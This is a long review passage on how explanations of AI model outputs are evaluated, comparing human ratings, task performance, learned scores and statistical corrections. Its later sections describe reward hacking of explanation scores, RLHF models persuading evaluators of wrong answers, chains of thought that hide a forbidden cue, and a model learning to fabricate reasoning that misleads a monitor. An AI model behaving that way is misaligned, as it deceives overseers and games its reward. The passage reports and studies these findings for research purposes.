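Hase and Bansal also tested whether students were more likely to predict correctly when they had rated an explanation higher, since comparing averages for whole explainers can miss a relationship for individual explanations. They found no evidence of this. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on the review data, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on the income data.

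These ranges include zero, but they also include relationships large enough to be useful. A gain of 5 points per step would mean a difference of roughly 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their results do not rule out an association. Even a clear association might not mean that highly rated explanations help people predict the model, because students might give higher ratings to explanations of cases that were already easy to predict.

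Other experiments give more direct reasons to doubt that people can tell how much they have learned. After the instructions and two practice rounds in Kares and colleagues' study, 96% of participants agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps, but they then got well over a third of their predictions wrong.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a similar gap for language models. Its 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as consistent.

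Some of the added confidence may come from seeing the same question a second time. But participants' written reasons suggest that explanations can also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The paper gives this as an example of how a persuasive detail can lead people away from a correct prediction.

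The average increase in confidence suggests that people overestimate how much explanations help, which agrees with Schuff, Adel and Vu's results on perceived predictability. It does not show that people confuse good explanations with bad ones, and confidence in a prediction is not the same as a rating of an explanation.

### When the task changes people's preferences

Even if people can judge what helps them, their judgment may apply only to the task they have just done. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of meals. A simulated AI decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its decisions either with examples of similar plates or with a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

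In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanations were examples or ingredient lists, and 62% of them said they would prefer the AI that gave examples. In the other experiment, people judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation. Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 68% found them more helpful.

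The explanations were almost the same in both experiments, so the reversal probably came from the task. Buçinca and colleagues think predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, which makes them prefer the kind that takes less effort. When people make their own decisions, they can skim an explanation and accept the recommendation. That account is plausible, though the researchers did not measure how closely people read the explanations.

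People were also worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the ingredient lists. When the recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with examples but only 48% with ingredient lists. When it was right, they answered correctly 78% of the time with examples and 81% with lists, not a significant difference.

This doesn't quite show that people preferred the less helpful explanation. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, those figures give an overall accuracy of about 74% with examples and 73% with lists. If the AI were right more than about 83% of the time, accuracy would be slightly higher with lists. People apparently failed to notice that the lists made errors harder to catch, but they could hardly have noticed if nobody told them which recommendations were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results.

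Ratings and accuracy were both higher when people received explanations. People rated the AI's help at 3.78 out of 5 with explanations and 3.26 without, and their accuracy was 74% with explanations and 68% without. Only 19 people received recommendations without explanations, and the statistical test of accuracy seems to have treated every answer as independent, so the 6-point gain is less certain than the paper suggests. Still, ratings seem most likely to detect coarse differences like this one, between having explanations and having none.

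### Plausible explanations that mislead

Language models make the problem harder because they can write fluent explanations for almost any answer. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that bacon is pork, which people in Morocco do not commonly eat. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave a false impression of how GPT-4 would behave.

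To measure this, Chen and colleagues used language models to write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Human annotators decided which answer the explanation implied, and skipped questions where it implied none. An explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer. On yes-or-no questions, precision averaged about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

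Other annotators' plausibility ratings would be a poor guide to that precision. The researchers compared four explanations for each original question, two from each model, and the correlation between plausibility and precision averaged 0.012. Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388, so they reflected some shared judgment, but that judgment was almost unrelated to precision.

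Chen and colleagues conclude that noise cannot explain the missing relationship. Noise probably would not have hidden a strong relationship, but it may have hidden a modest one. Precision is also noisy, because annotators could infer an answer for only a little over half of the related questions, which leaves about six per explanation. The four explanations were probably also similar in quality.

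A wider range might have produced a higher correlation. In a separate check, the researchers forced models to defend answers the models had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Annotators would probably have found many of those explanations implausible, because the explanations defended wrong answers. Plausibility may therefore help reject very bad explanations but be almost useless for choosing among good-looking ones.

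### From ratings to a learned score

A learned score adds another source of error, because it predicts ratings imperfectly. Suppose ratings correlate with helpfulness at 0.4 and a learned score correlates with ratings at 0.5, about the level PASTA reached on its match question. If the score is related to helpfulness only through the ratings, its correlation with helpfulness is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20.

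Given those two correlations, the real figure could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.99, depending on which part of the ratings the score has learned. The score could be more useful than the ratings themselves if it has learned to recognize helpful content, but useless or misleading if it has learned to rate large heatmaps highly. Testing a learned score against ratings cannot distinguish these cases, however many ratings are used.

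The wording of the questions is another obstacle. Buçinca and colleagues asked whether the AI had helped. The questions in PASTA and the football study were about other things, so people could not report what helped them even if they knew.

### The case for collecting ratings anyway

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats it as established that simulatability correlates positively with people's judgments of usefulness. It estimates how useful an explanation is to people by measuring how well a second model can predict the explained model's outputs. Hase and Bansal's results are compatible with such a correlation but do not establish it.

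A better defence of ratings is that an explanation can only help people who read it. Suppose one explanation improves readers' accuracy by 10 points but only 30% of users read it, while another improves accuracy by 5 points and 80% read it. The average gain across all users is 3 points for the first and 4 for the second. Satisfaction could therefore matter a great deal if it determines whether people read explanations. To test that, researchers would have to record what people read when reading is optional.

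Measuring performance also requires many answers. A study needs roughly 1,500 independent answers with explanations, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65%. That is feasible for comparing two explainers but not for scoring thousands of individual explanations, which PASTA does with five raters per explanation.

Replacing people with LLMs is cheaper, but an LLM can sometimes predict the model without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the ConSim experiments. They chose test cases so that the explained model was wrong on half of them, so an LLM that always gave the correct answer would match the model 50% of the time. An LLM that received only the task description and the class names, with no information about the model, matched it on more than 70% of cases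 in several datasets, evidently because it made many of the same mistakes.

Explanations changed the scores only slightly, even when their content differed greatly. One method described the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another used "Professor" and "Faculty". On the set of classes that included dentists, both methods scored 0.712.

ConSim addresses this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the LLM has to learn what each label means. But Poché and colleagues found that simply naming the class behind each label beat every real explainer. They recommend including this as a baseline and testing more cases that the explained model gets wrong.

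Different measures of performance can also give different results. Hase and Bansal's prototype method improved accuracy by 9.5 points when students predicted the output for an altered version of a case they had just seen explained. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points when they had to apply what they had learned to new cases, although this could be due to chance. A rating cannot match both results, so some of the gap between ratings and performance comes from disagreement over what counts as help.

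Better rating questions might narrow the rest of the gap. People could rate how much an explanation helped them with a specific task, after learning how many of their predictions were right. None of these experiments appears to have given participants that feedback before asking for ratings.

Researchers can find out which rating questions track improvement in people's predictions by collecting predictions and ratings from the same people. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a model's output and rated how understandable, plausible and helpful the explanation was. A metric's designers could do the same on a small sample that includes some deliberately misleading explanations, and keep the question whose answers best track the improvement.

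## Training models to earn higher explanation scores

Developers can use a learned score to train a model to produce higher-scoring explanations, as well as to measure explanation quality. Errors in the score matter more in training because they allow reward hacking, in which the model raises its score by producing the kinds of explanation that the score overrates.

Suppose people rate several hundred free-text explanations of loan decisions. The longer ones usually cover more of the applicant's circumstances and get higher ratings, so a crude learned score might be

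score = 2 + 0.05 × number of words, up to a maximum of 5

"The model declined the loan because the applicant missed two payments last year" has 13 words and scores 2.65. A 40-word explanation that also covers income and existing debts scores 4. For explanations like these, the formula could track ratings fairly well. But a language model trained to maximize the score can reach 5 by repeating the point about missed payments until the explanation is 60 words long, and people might rate that explanation 2.

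The formula worked as a measurement because length and content were correlated in explanations that nobody had written to satisfy it. Training can break that link. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 case in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model on a score learned from upvotes on a question-and-answer site, and the model produced long answers of lower quality.

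Picking the best-scoring of several ordinary explanations is less risky than training a model to earn higher scores. Suppose each score is the explanation's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An explanation that scores 2 points above average will then typically be 1 point better than average, with error accounting for the other point. Training might not improve quality at all, because it can produce explanations unlike any that people rated. For instance, steering RISE towards higher PASTA scores reduced one map's faithfulness by two thirds. Even a score that predicted plausibility ratings perfectly could be a poor target, since Chen and colleagues found that those ratings were almost unrelated to whether an explanation correctly implied the model's other answers.

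### Ranking instead of regression

Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, studied how to build a score that works as a training target. Each explanation in their study justifies labelling a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "a man is playing guitar on stage" and "a musician is performing" are labelled entailment because the first sentence supports the second.

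Each pair of sentences has five explanations of graded quality.

| Tier | Where it comes from | Score range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | People, for an earlier dataset called e-SNLI | 0.70–1.00 | Playing guitar on stage is a form of musical performance |
| Good | Template | 0.50–0.85 | The premise entails the hypothesis because they convey compatible information |
| Fair | Template | 0.30–0.70 | The premise supports the hypothesis |
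| Poor | Template with the wrong label | 0.10–0.50 | This is a contradiction because the premise and hypothesis are different |
| Nonsense | Template | 0.00–0.30 | A sentence about penguins and quantum mechanics |

A program draws a random score from the tier's range, then adds 0.05 if the explanation names the label and 0.03 if it uses words such as "because" or "therefore". It subtracts 0.10 from gold and good explanations of fewer than 15 words. Padding a short gold explanation to 15 words, with "therefore" and the label's name among the additions, could raise its score by 0.18 without improving its content. These scores have a milder version of the flaw in the invented loan score.

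People wrote the gold explanations, but nobody rated the five tiers for this study. The paper's section on "human validation" compares the trained scorers with the tiers' designed order, and the annotator agreement figures it reports come from e-SNLI.

Regression trains a scorer to match each label as closely as possible. A ranking loss compares the explanations of the same case with one another. The ranking loss that did best in the study, ListNet, first converts the labels into shares by raising e to the power of each label and dividing by the total. It does the same with the predicted scores, then calculates

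loss = −(sum of each label's share × the logarithm of the predicted share)

Here are both losses for three explanations and two invented scorers.

| | Label | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.9 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Middling explanation | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Bad explanation | 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| Mean squared error | | **0.10** | 1.00 |
| ListNet loss | | 1.09 | **1.05** |

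The labels' shares are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. Scorer A's shares are all close to 0.33, so its ListNet loss is 0.47 × 1.08 + 0.32 × 1.10 + 0.21 × 1.12, or 1.09. Scorer B's scores are all 1 too high, but the gaps between them are right, so its shares match the labels' exactly and its ListNet loss is the lowest possible, 1.05. A has the lower regression loss because its scores are near the labels on average, even though they hardly differ from one another.

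The gaps between scores matter in reinforcement learning, where a model writes explanations, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored higher than expected. In the guitar example, the regression scorer gave the gold explanation 0.51 and the nonsense 0.48, a difference easily lost in the noise of training. The ListNet scorer gave them 0.91 and 0.13.

| Loss used to train the scorer | Spread of scores, relative to labels | Steps until training settled | Quality, out of 5 | Errors |
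|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.09 | never | 2.9 | 34% |
| Preferences between pairs | 0.12 | 3,200 | 3.2 | 18% |
| ListNet | 0.92 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 9% |

The difference is large, but a weak regression scorer may explain it as much as regression itself does. Squared error is lowest when a scorer predicts every label exactly, and it pushes scores towards the average only when the scorer cannot distinguish the explanations. Distinguishing a relevant sentence from one about penguins is easy, and four larger models ranked the tiers perfectly. Yet the regression scorer ranked only 62% of pairs in the designed order, compared with 87% for ListNet and 50% for guessing.

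The training record raises the same doubt. If the regression scores had hardly varied, their squared error should have stayed near the variance of the labels, roughly 0.05 to 0.07 judging by the tiers' ranges, but the paper reports 0.034. Stretching the regression scores to ListNet's range and training again would separate the effect of narrow gaps from the effect of a wrong order.

Bailleux and colleagues do not say who or what gave the quality scores out of 5. If a program based on the same formula gave them, the rise to 4.1 shows only that training reached its target. The study also did not test faithfulness. Its scorers reward coherence, factual accuracy and relevance in justifying a label. That label was supplied in advance, so there was no model decision for an explanation to misrepresent. The result is about how to train stably towards a score, regardless of what the score measures.

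### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval can mislead the people who give it. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model to predict people's judgments and then trains a language model to maximize the reward model's prediction. Their language model, Llama 2 7B from 2023, answered questions about long stories and wrote an argument for each answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide whether the answer was right.

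After training, the answers were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators approved them more often. With a reward model that had learned from general user preferences, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model made for this task, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a separate programming experiment, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

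A later check of the code found serious problems, which Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri investigated in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the program cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The reward models never received the stories, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. Because of these problems, the language model could not learn to answer correctly.

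Chandna and Fluri reran the version with general preferences, using full stories and the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they restored the shortened stories but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so the original pattern also depended on other details of the setup. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

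*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers have to shorten inputs and that real evaluators often lack the time to check a long text.

The numbers are therefore weak evidence about RLHF in which the reward model has the relevant facts. But the flawed setup is closer than the repaired one to how people rate explanations. People who rate an explanation by eye never see what the model relied on, just as these reward models never received the story, and giving the raters a longer input would not show them what the model relied on.

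### Rewarding explanations that hide a cue

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested that problem directly by putting a forbidden cue in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentioned that the model had used it. The explanations were chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.

In one task, called Math Book, Llama 3.1 8B solved multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt included the solution along with an instruction not to use it. In the other, BiasQA, the model chose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned a profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. To find out whether the cue had influenced an answer, the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and ran the model again. They counted an explanation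 as unfaithful if three things were true:

- the answer was correct (Math Book) or stereotypical (BiasQA)
- the answer was no longer so without the cue
- the explanation did not mention the cue

Existing reward models could not detect when an answer used the solution without disclosing it. They gave high scores to correct answers that did this and lower scores to correct answers that disclosed using the solution.

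The first experiment used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. On BiasQA, this selection raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the stereotype rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. On Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and acknowledgments fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The Math Book result is less damning than it looks, because the advantage of having the solution in the prompt shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Much of the accuracy gain therefore came from choosing better answers, not from more copying.

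The researchers then had the model write ten responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. They trained the model to produce responses like the highest-scoring one more often and responses like the lowest-scoring one less often.

Their remedy gives the reward model causal information. If removing the cue changes the answer, a program adds a sentence to the response before scoring, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model needs no retraining because it already penalizes such admissions. The table shows the version that adds the sentence only when the answer matches the cue and stops matching after the cue is removed.

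| Training | Unfaithful explanations, Math Book | Unfaithful explanations, BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Smaller reward model, with causal information | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Larger reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Larger reward model, with causal information | 23.6% | 12.3% |

These figures are for the model's single most likely response. When the researchers took the majority answer from 16 responses, ordinary training with the larger reward model raised the BiasQA figure from 14.1% to 25.0%, and causal information lowered it to 11.7%. On Math Book, ordinary training raised the figure from 27.2% to 33.9%, and causal information lowered it only to 32.5%.

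Ordinary training increased unfaithful explanations in six of the eight comparisons with the untrained model, and the remedy reduced them in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary training. Both effects seem real in these two tasks, but they vary greatly in size. One reason may be that answers to hard algebra problems can change between runs by chance, which would wrongly attach the sentence to some responses.

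The remedy also works less directly than its name suggests. The model loses reward for relying on the cue, but an honest response gets no more reward than a dishonest one, because the program adds the same sentence whether or not the explanation already mentioned the cue. Penalising reliance is still useful, since a model that stops using the solution no longer has that influence to disclose. The study also measured faithfulness by removing the same cues that the remedy removes, so its figures don't cover influences that nobody thought to test.

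### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

Another option is to leave the reasoning unscored. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, from The Indian Express, describes guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 that recommend hiding a model's chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. This is meant to keep the reasoning useful to monitors, the people or programs that check it for signs of misconduct.

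Suppose a model writes "I'll edit the test so that my code passes" and then does so. A grader that reads this can lower the reward, but the model can regain it either by not editing the test or by not writing the sentence. A grader that sees only the code gives the model no direct incentive to omit the sentence, but has to detect the cheating some other way. As evidence of the danger of grading reasoning, Ferreira and colleagues cite Baker et al. (2025), who trained a model while a monitor checked its reasoning and found that it learned to fabricate reasoning that misled the monitor.

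OpenAI wants to protect monitorability, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The company measures monitorability during training and again before release. This lets it score the reasoning without making the score a training target, at least as long as developers don't keep adjusting the training until the score improves.

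The separation has not always held. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let some graders read the chain of thought while training recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence on whether this damaged monitorability and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. Redwood is an outside AI safety group, but its review drew on discussions with OpenAI staff.

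Withholding the reasoning does not guarantee that it stays informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* concludes that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully degrade monitorability, although an overall result like this can hide a decline on tasks that need little reasoning. By December 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company had found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

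### What each approach gives up

Training on explanation scores is the most direct way to get explanations that people like, and that may be enough for a tutoring program or a customer-service chatbot. But the developer can no longer use a learned score as evidence of quality once a model has trained on it, because a high value may mean that the explanation is better or that the model has exploited an error in the score. The developer can tell which only with fresh ratings or a metric that wasn't used in training. A ListNet score is also only relative, like Bradley-Terry strengths, so it can't be used to judge whether the best explanation is good enough.

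Using causal information is the only one of these approaches that ties the reward to what drove the decision. It requires a second run for every response, which takes little compute, but also a list of influences to test, which takes more work. Someone can remove a planted solution from a prompt, but it is much harder to remove every hint of an applicant's ethnicity from a loan file. The model may also start relying on a cue outside the list, since it can still be rewarded for using that cue without mentioning it.

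Keeping graders away from the reasoning costs nothing to run and needs no such list. But it doesn't improve the reasoning, and nearly a quarter of the Math Book explanations were unfaithful before any of Ferreira and colleagues' preference training. It also leaves open how to score the explanation a user reads, if that is separate from the chain of thought. A developer could train that explanation on human ratings, leave the chain of thought alone, and check a sample for cases where their reasons differ. This check would catch only the contradictions that are visible in the chain of thought. And because the same network writes both texts, training the explanation to please people might still change the chain of thought.

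## Rules for combining human and automated scores

Combining human ratings with an automated metric serves two purposes. The first is to judge an explanation by several qualities at once, such as how highly people rate it and how faithful it is, which requires deciding how much each quality matters. The second is to estimate the average rating people would give an explainer's output from fewer human ratings, which is a statistical problem with a known solution.

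### Four rules for judging an explanation

Suppose explanation A has a human score of 0.9 and a faithfulness score of 0.2, both out of 1. A could be a map that highlights the wolf in a photo when the classifier relied on the snow. Explanation B scores 0.6 on both.

| Rule | A | B | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on the human score | 0.69 | 0.60 | A |
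| Product | 0.18 | 0.36 | B |
| Faithfulness of at least 0.5 | fails | passes | B |
| Pareto ranking | first | first | tie |

A weighted sum fixes how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in faithfulness makes up for a loss of 0.1 in the human score, but if the human score has a weight of 0.7, the gain must be 0.23. Explanation A overtakes explanation B once the weight on the human score passes 0.57, so two people who choose weights of 0.5 and 0.6 will disagree about which explanation is better, and they can't settle the disagreement with data.

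The weights in a combined score reflect each score's influence only if the two scores vary by similar amounts. If human scores range from 0.2 to 0.9 but automated faithfulness scores range only from 0.05 to 0.10, equal weights produce totals that differ almost entirely because of the human scores. Dividing each score by its standard deviation fixes this, but an explanation's total then depends on which other explanations are in the set.

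Multiplying the two scores favours balance. Doubling one score makes up for halving the other, and a zero on either makes the product zero. Even with a perfect human score, A would rank below B, because its product would be only 0.2. Multiplication requires a meaningful zero, which a five-point scale lacks, so the ranking can depend on how the ratings are rescaled. Suppose one explanation has a rating of 2 and a faithfulness of 0.8, and another has a rating of 4 and a faithfulness of 0.3. Dividing the ratings by 5 gives products of 0.32 and 0.24, so the first explanation ranks higher. Rescaling the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 gives 0.20 and 0.23, so the second ranks higher.

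A threshold implies that no amount of approval can make up for faithfulness below 0.5, and that extra faithfulness above 0.5 does not improve the result. This suits a hospital or a court, where a convincing but false account of a decision can do serious harm. But a fixed cut-off needs a consistent scale, and deletion scores change with how a program removes pixels. In their simulated tests of REX, Stradiotti and colleagues instead set their cut-offs at the worst 10% of explanations. This avoids the problem of scale, but the same share of explanations fails however good the explainer is.

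Pareto ranking, which Schuff and colleagues used for their HotpotQA leaderboard, assumes only that more of each quality is better. It ranks A and B equally, but would rank an explanation that scored 0.5 on both qualities below B. If ten explanations have two unrelated scores each, about three tie for first place on average, and with three unrelated scores about five do.

For most uses, setting a faithfulness threshold and then ranking by human score seems easiest to defend, provided the faithfulness metric is sound. Keeping both numbers is still useful. A faithful map of the snow might have a human score of 0.2 and a faithfulness of 0.9, for an equally weighted total of 0.55, the same as A. But the snow map's problem requires a better classifier, not the better explainer that A needs.

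### Fitting the weights to human feedback

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to set the weights of the metrics it combines. The tool starts with a task description and a small set of outputs that people have rated. An LLM proposes 17 new metrics, most of which are instructions for an LLM judge to grade a single quality. The tool adds these to a bank of 48 published metrics and picks the 30 whose descriptions best fit the task. It scores the rated outputs on all 30, converts the scores to a common scale and weights each metric by how well it tracks the ratings. It then keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, refits those weights and writes a report on the result.

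The fitting method is partial least squares. In the simple form that Ryan and colleagues describe, each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the ratings. If three metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. Ordinary regression would also estimate what each metric adds to the others, which it can't do reliably with 30 metrics and 80 ratings. Liedeker and colleagues' regressions on counterfactual metrics had a similar shortage of data. But with the simpler weights, two nearly identical metrics both receive full weight, so the quality they share counts twice.

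The paper's main results cover five tasks: simplifying sentences, answering as a chatbot, describing products, completing code and planning travel. None involves explanations of a model's outputs. With the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge, the combined metric's Kendall correlations with human feedback ranged from 0.15 to 0.38, higher than any of the alternatives on all five tasks. Most of the leads were small. The largest was on product descriptions, where an ordinary LLM judge reached 0.27 and the combined metric 0.38, but the judge's margin of error was 0.13. The paper reports a best improvement of 33.4% over an LLM judge, although the increase from 0.27 to 0.38 is about 40%.

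Performance levelled off at about 80 rated examples on the three tasks where Ryan and colleagues varied the number. The travel task had only 37 examples for fitting, and its results were erratic: the correlation was 0.37 using Qwen but −0.03 using GPT-4o-mini. They also found that metrics built with one LLM did worse when another LLM ran them, so a team would have to repeat the fitting whenever it changed its judge.

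American Express, some of whose researchers worked on the project, describes the result in *When Human Feedback Is Scarce, How Do You Evaluate AI?* (2026) as a reliable proxy for how people judge quality. The correlations are too low to support that description, even allowing for noise in the feedback. On sentence simplification, for example, a correlation of 0.32 means the metric puts about two thirds of pairs in the right order.

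AutoMetrics learns its score from human ratings, so if raters prefer less faithful explanations, it will give faithfulness little or even negative weight. Ratings cannot determine how much faithfulness should count.

### How practitioners read the scores

People also have to interpret the scores they are given. In *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026), nine AI researchers and practitioners described how they evaluate generated explanations or similar text. Those in industry almost always relied on automated judges because collecting human ratings took too long, but participants found the scores hard to interpret and verify. One said the most important issue was "making sense of the score". Another trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgment, though for explanations this check usually tests only plausibility.

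The researchers then built a tool, also called ExCritique, for inspecting explanations that a model gives for its answers to multiple-choice questions about images. It displays three automated scores, each from 0 to 1:

- Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms.
- Concept attribution is the share of the relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.
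- Contrastiveness is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the others. A program hides the answers in the explanation, and another model estimates how likely the remaining text is to imply each answer. The score is the figure for the chosen answer divided by the total for all the answers.

In one example, the model described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic when the correct answer was competitive. The explanation mentioned both animals, so its concept attribution was 1.00. Its visual fidelity was 0.33, partly because some claims relied on general knowledge that no photograph could confirm. The text implied "symbiotic" with a probability of 0.915 and "competitive" with a probability of 0.995, so its contrastiveness was 0.915/(0.915 + 0.995), or 0.48. The explanation therefore supported the correct answer better than the model's answer.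 Its three scores still average 0.60, but a threshold of 0.5 on each score would have rejected it.

The same thresholds would have failed on another example, in which the model said that two solutions were equally concentrated although one visibly contained more particles in the same volume. Its explanation scored 0.50 for concept attribution, 0.75 for visual fidelity and 1.00 for contrastiveness, so it passes all three thresholds and averages 0.75. No rule for combining scores can detect an error that the scores don't reflect. None of the three scores measures faithfulness either, and both explanations may accurately reflect the model's mistaken reasoning.

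ExCritique keeps the scores separate. Users select a range on each one, for instance high concept attribution with low visual fidelity, and then read the explanations where the scores disagree. Sixteen people spent ten minutes with this tool and ten with a spreadsheet-like version without these filters. They flagged an average of 2.4 potential problems with ExCritique and 1.7 with the spreadsheet. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and nobody checked whether the problems were real. Participants felt that they understood the metrics better with ExCritique, but they did not trust them significantly more. One asked for examples of what a score of 0.5 means, which users would need to know to set a threshold.

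### Correcting an automated average

When the aim is to find out how people would rate an explainer on average, there is no need to choose between human ratings and an automated metric. For any metric on the same scale as the ratings,

average rating = average score + average of (rating − score)

A program can calculate the average score from many unrated explanations. A small rated sample is enough to estimate the other term, the metric's average error.

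Human ratings of some explanations can be used to remove an automated metric's bias, however bad the metric is. Suppose people have rated 100 of an explainer's explanations and another 1,000 are unrated. A learned metric gives the unrated explanations an average score of 3.9. It gives the rated ones an average of 3.8, but people gave them an average of 3.4, so the metric's scores are 0.4 too high. The corrected estimate is 3.9 − 0.4, or 3.5.

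In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used a version of this idea to evaluate summaries and answers to questions. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They note that the version for averages is closely related to a long-established technique in survey sampling.

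The simple correction has a weakness, which is that the measured error is itself uncertain. Suppose that ratings and scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The difference between them then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5, or 1, so it is as noisy as the ratings alone. Adding the uncertainty from the unrated explanations makes the corrected estimate slightly *worse* than ignoring the metric. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the metric an adjustable weight, λ:

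estimate = average rating + λ × (average score on unrated explanations − average score on rated explanations)

With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, 3.4 + (3.9 − 3.8), or 3.5. With λ = 0 it is the average rating alone, 3.4. If n explanations are rated, N are unrated and ρ is the correlation between ratings and scores, the variance of the estimate is

1/n + λ² × (1/N + 1/n) − 2λρ/n

The first term is the uncertainty in the average rating, and the second is the uncertainty in the difference between the two average scores. The third is negative because the two errors partly cancel. If the rated sample happens to contain unusually good explanations, both its ratings and its scores will be too high, and the formula subtracts those scores. The variance is lowest when λ = ρ/(1 + n/N), which is 0.45 in this example and gives an estimate of about 3.45. Substituting that value gives

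variance = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

With 100 rated and 1,000 unrated explanations and a correlation of 0.5, the expression in the second bracket is 1 − 0.25 × 0.91, or 0.77. Combined with the metric, the 100 ratings are therefore as informative as about 129 ratings alone (100/0.77).

| Correlation with ratings | What 100 ratings are worth, simple correction | What 100 ratings are worth, best λ | 95% margin of error, best λ |
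|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no use) | 48 | 100 | ±0.20 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 109 | ±0.19 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 129 | ±0.17 |
| 0.7 | 143 | 180 | ±0.15 |
| 0.9 | 333 | 379 | ±0.10 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning a study. With plenty of unrated cases, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the automated and human scores. PASTA's correlation of about 0.50 on its match question would save roughly a quarter of the ratings, and most of the other metrics tested against human ratings of explanations would save much less.

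### Why the savings are often small

Noise in the ratings also limits how much a metric can reduce the number of ratings needed. If half of the variance in single ratings is noise, even a perfect metric would correlate with them at only 0.71, so it could at most halve the number needed for a given precision.

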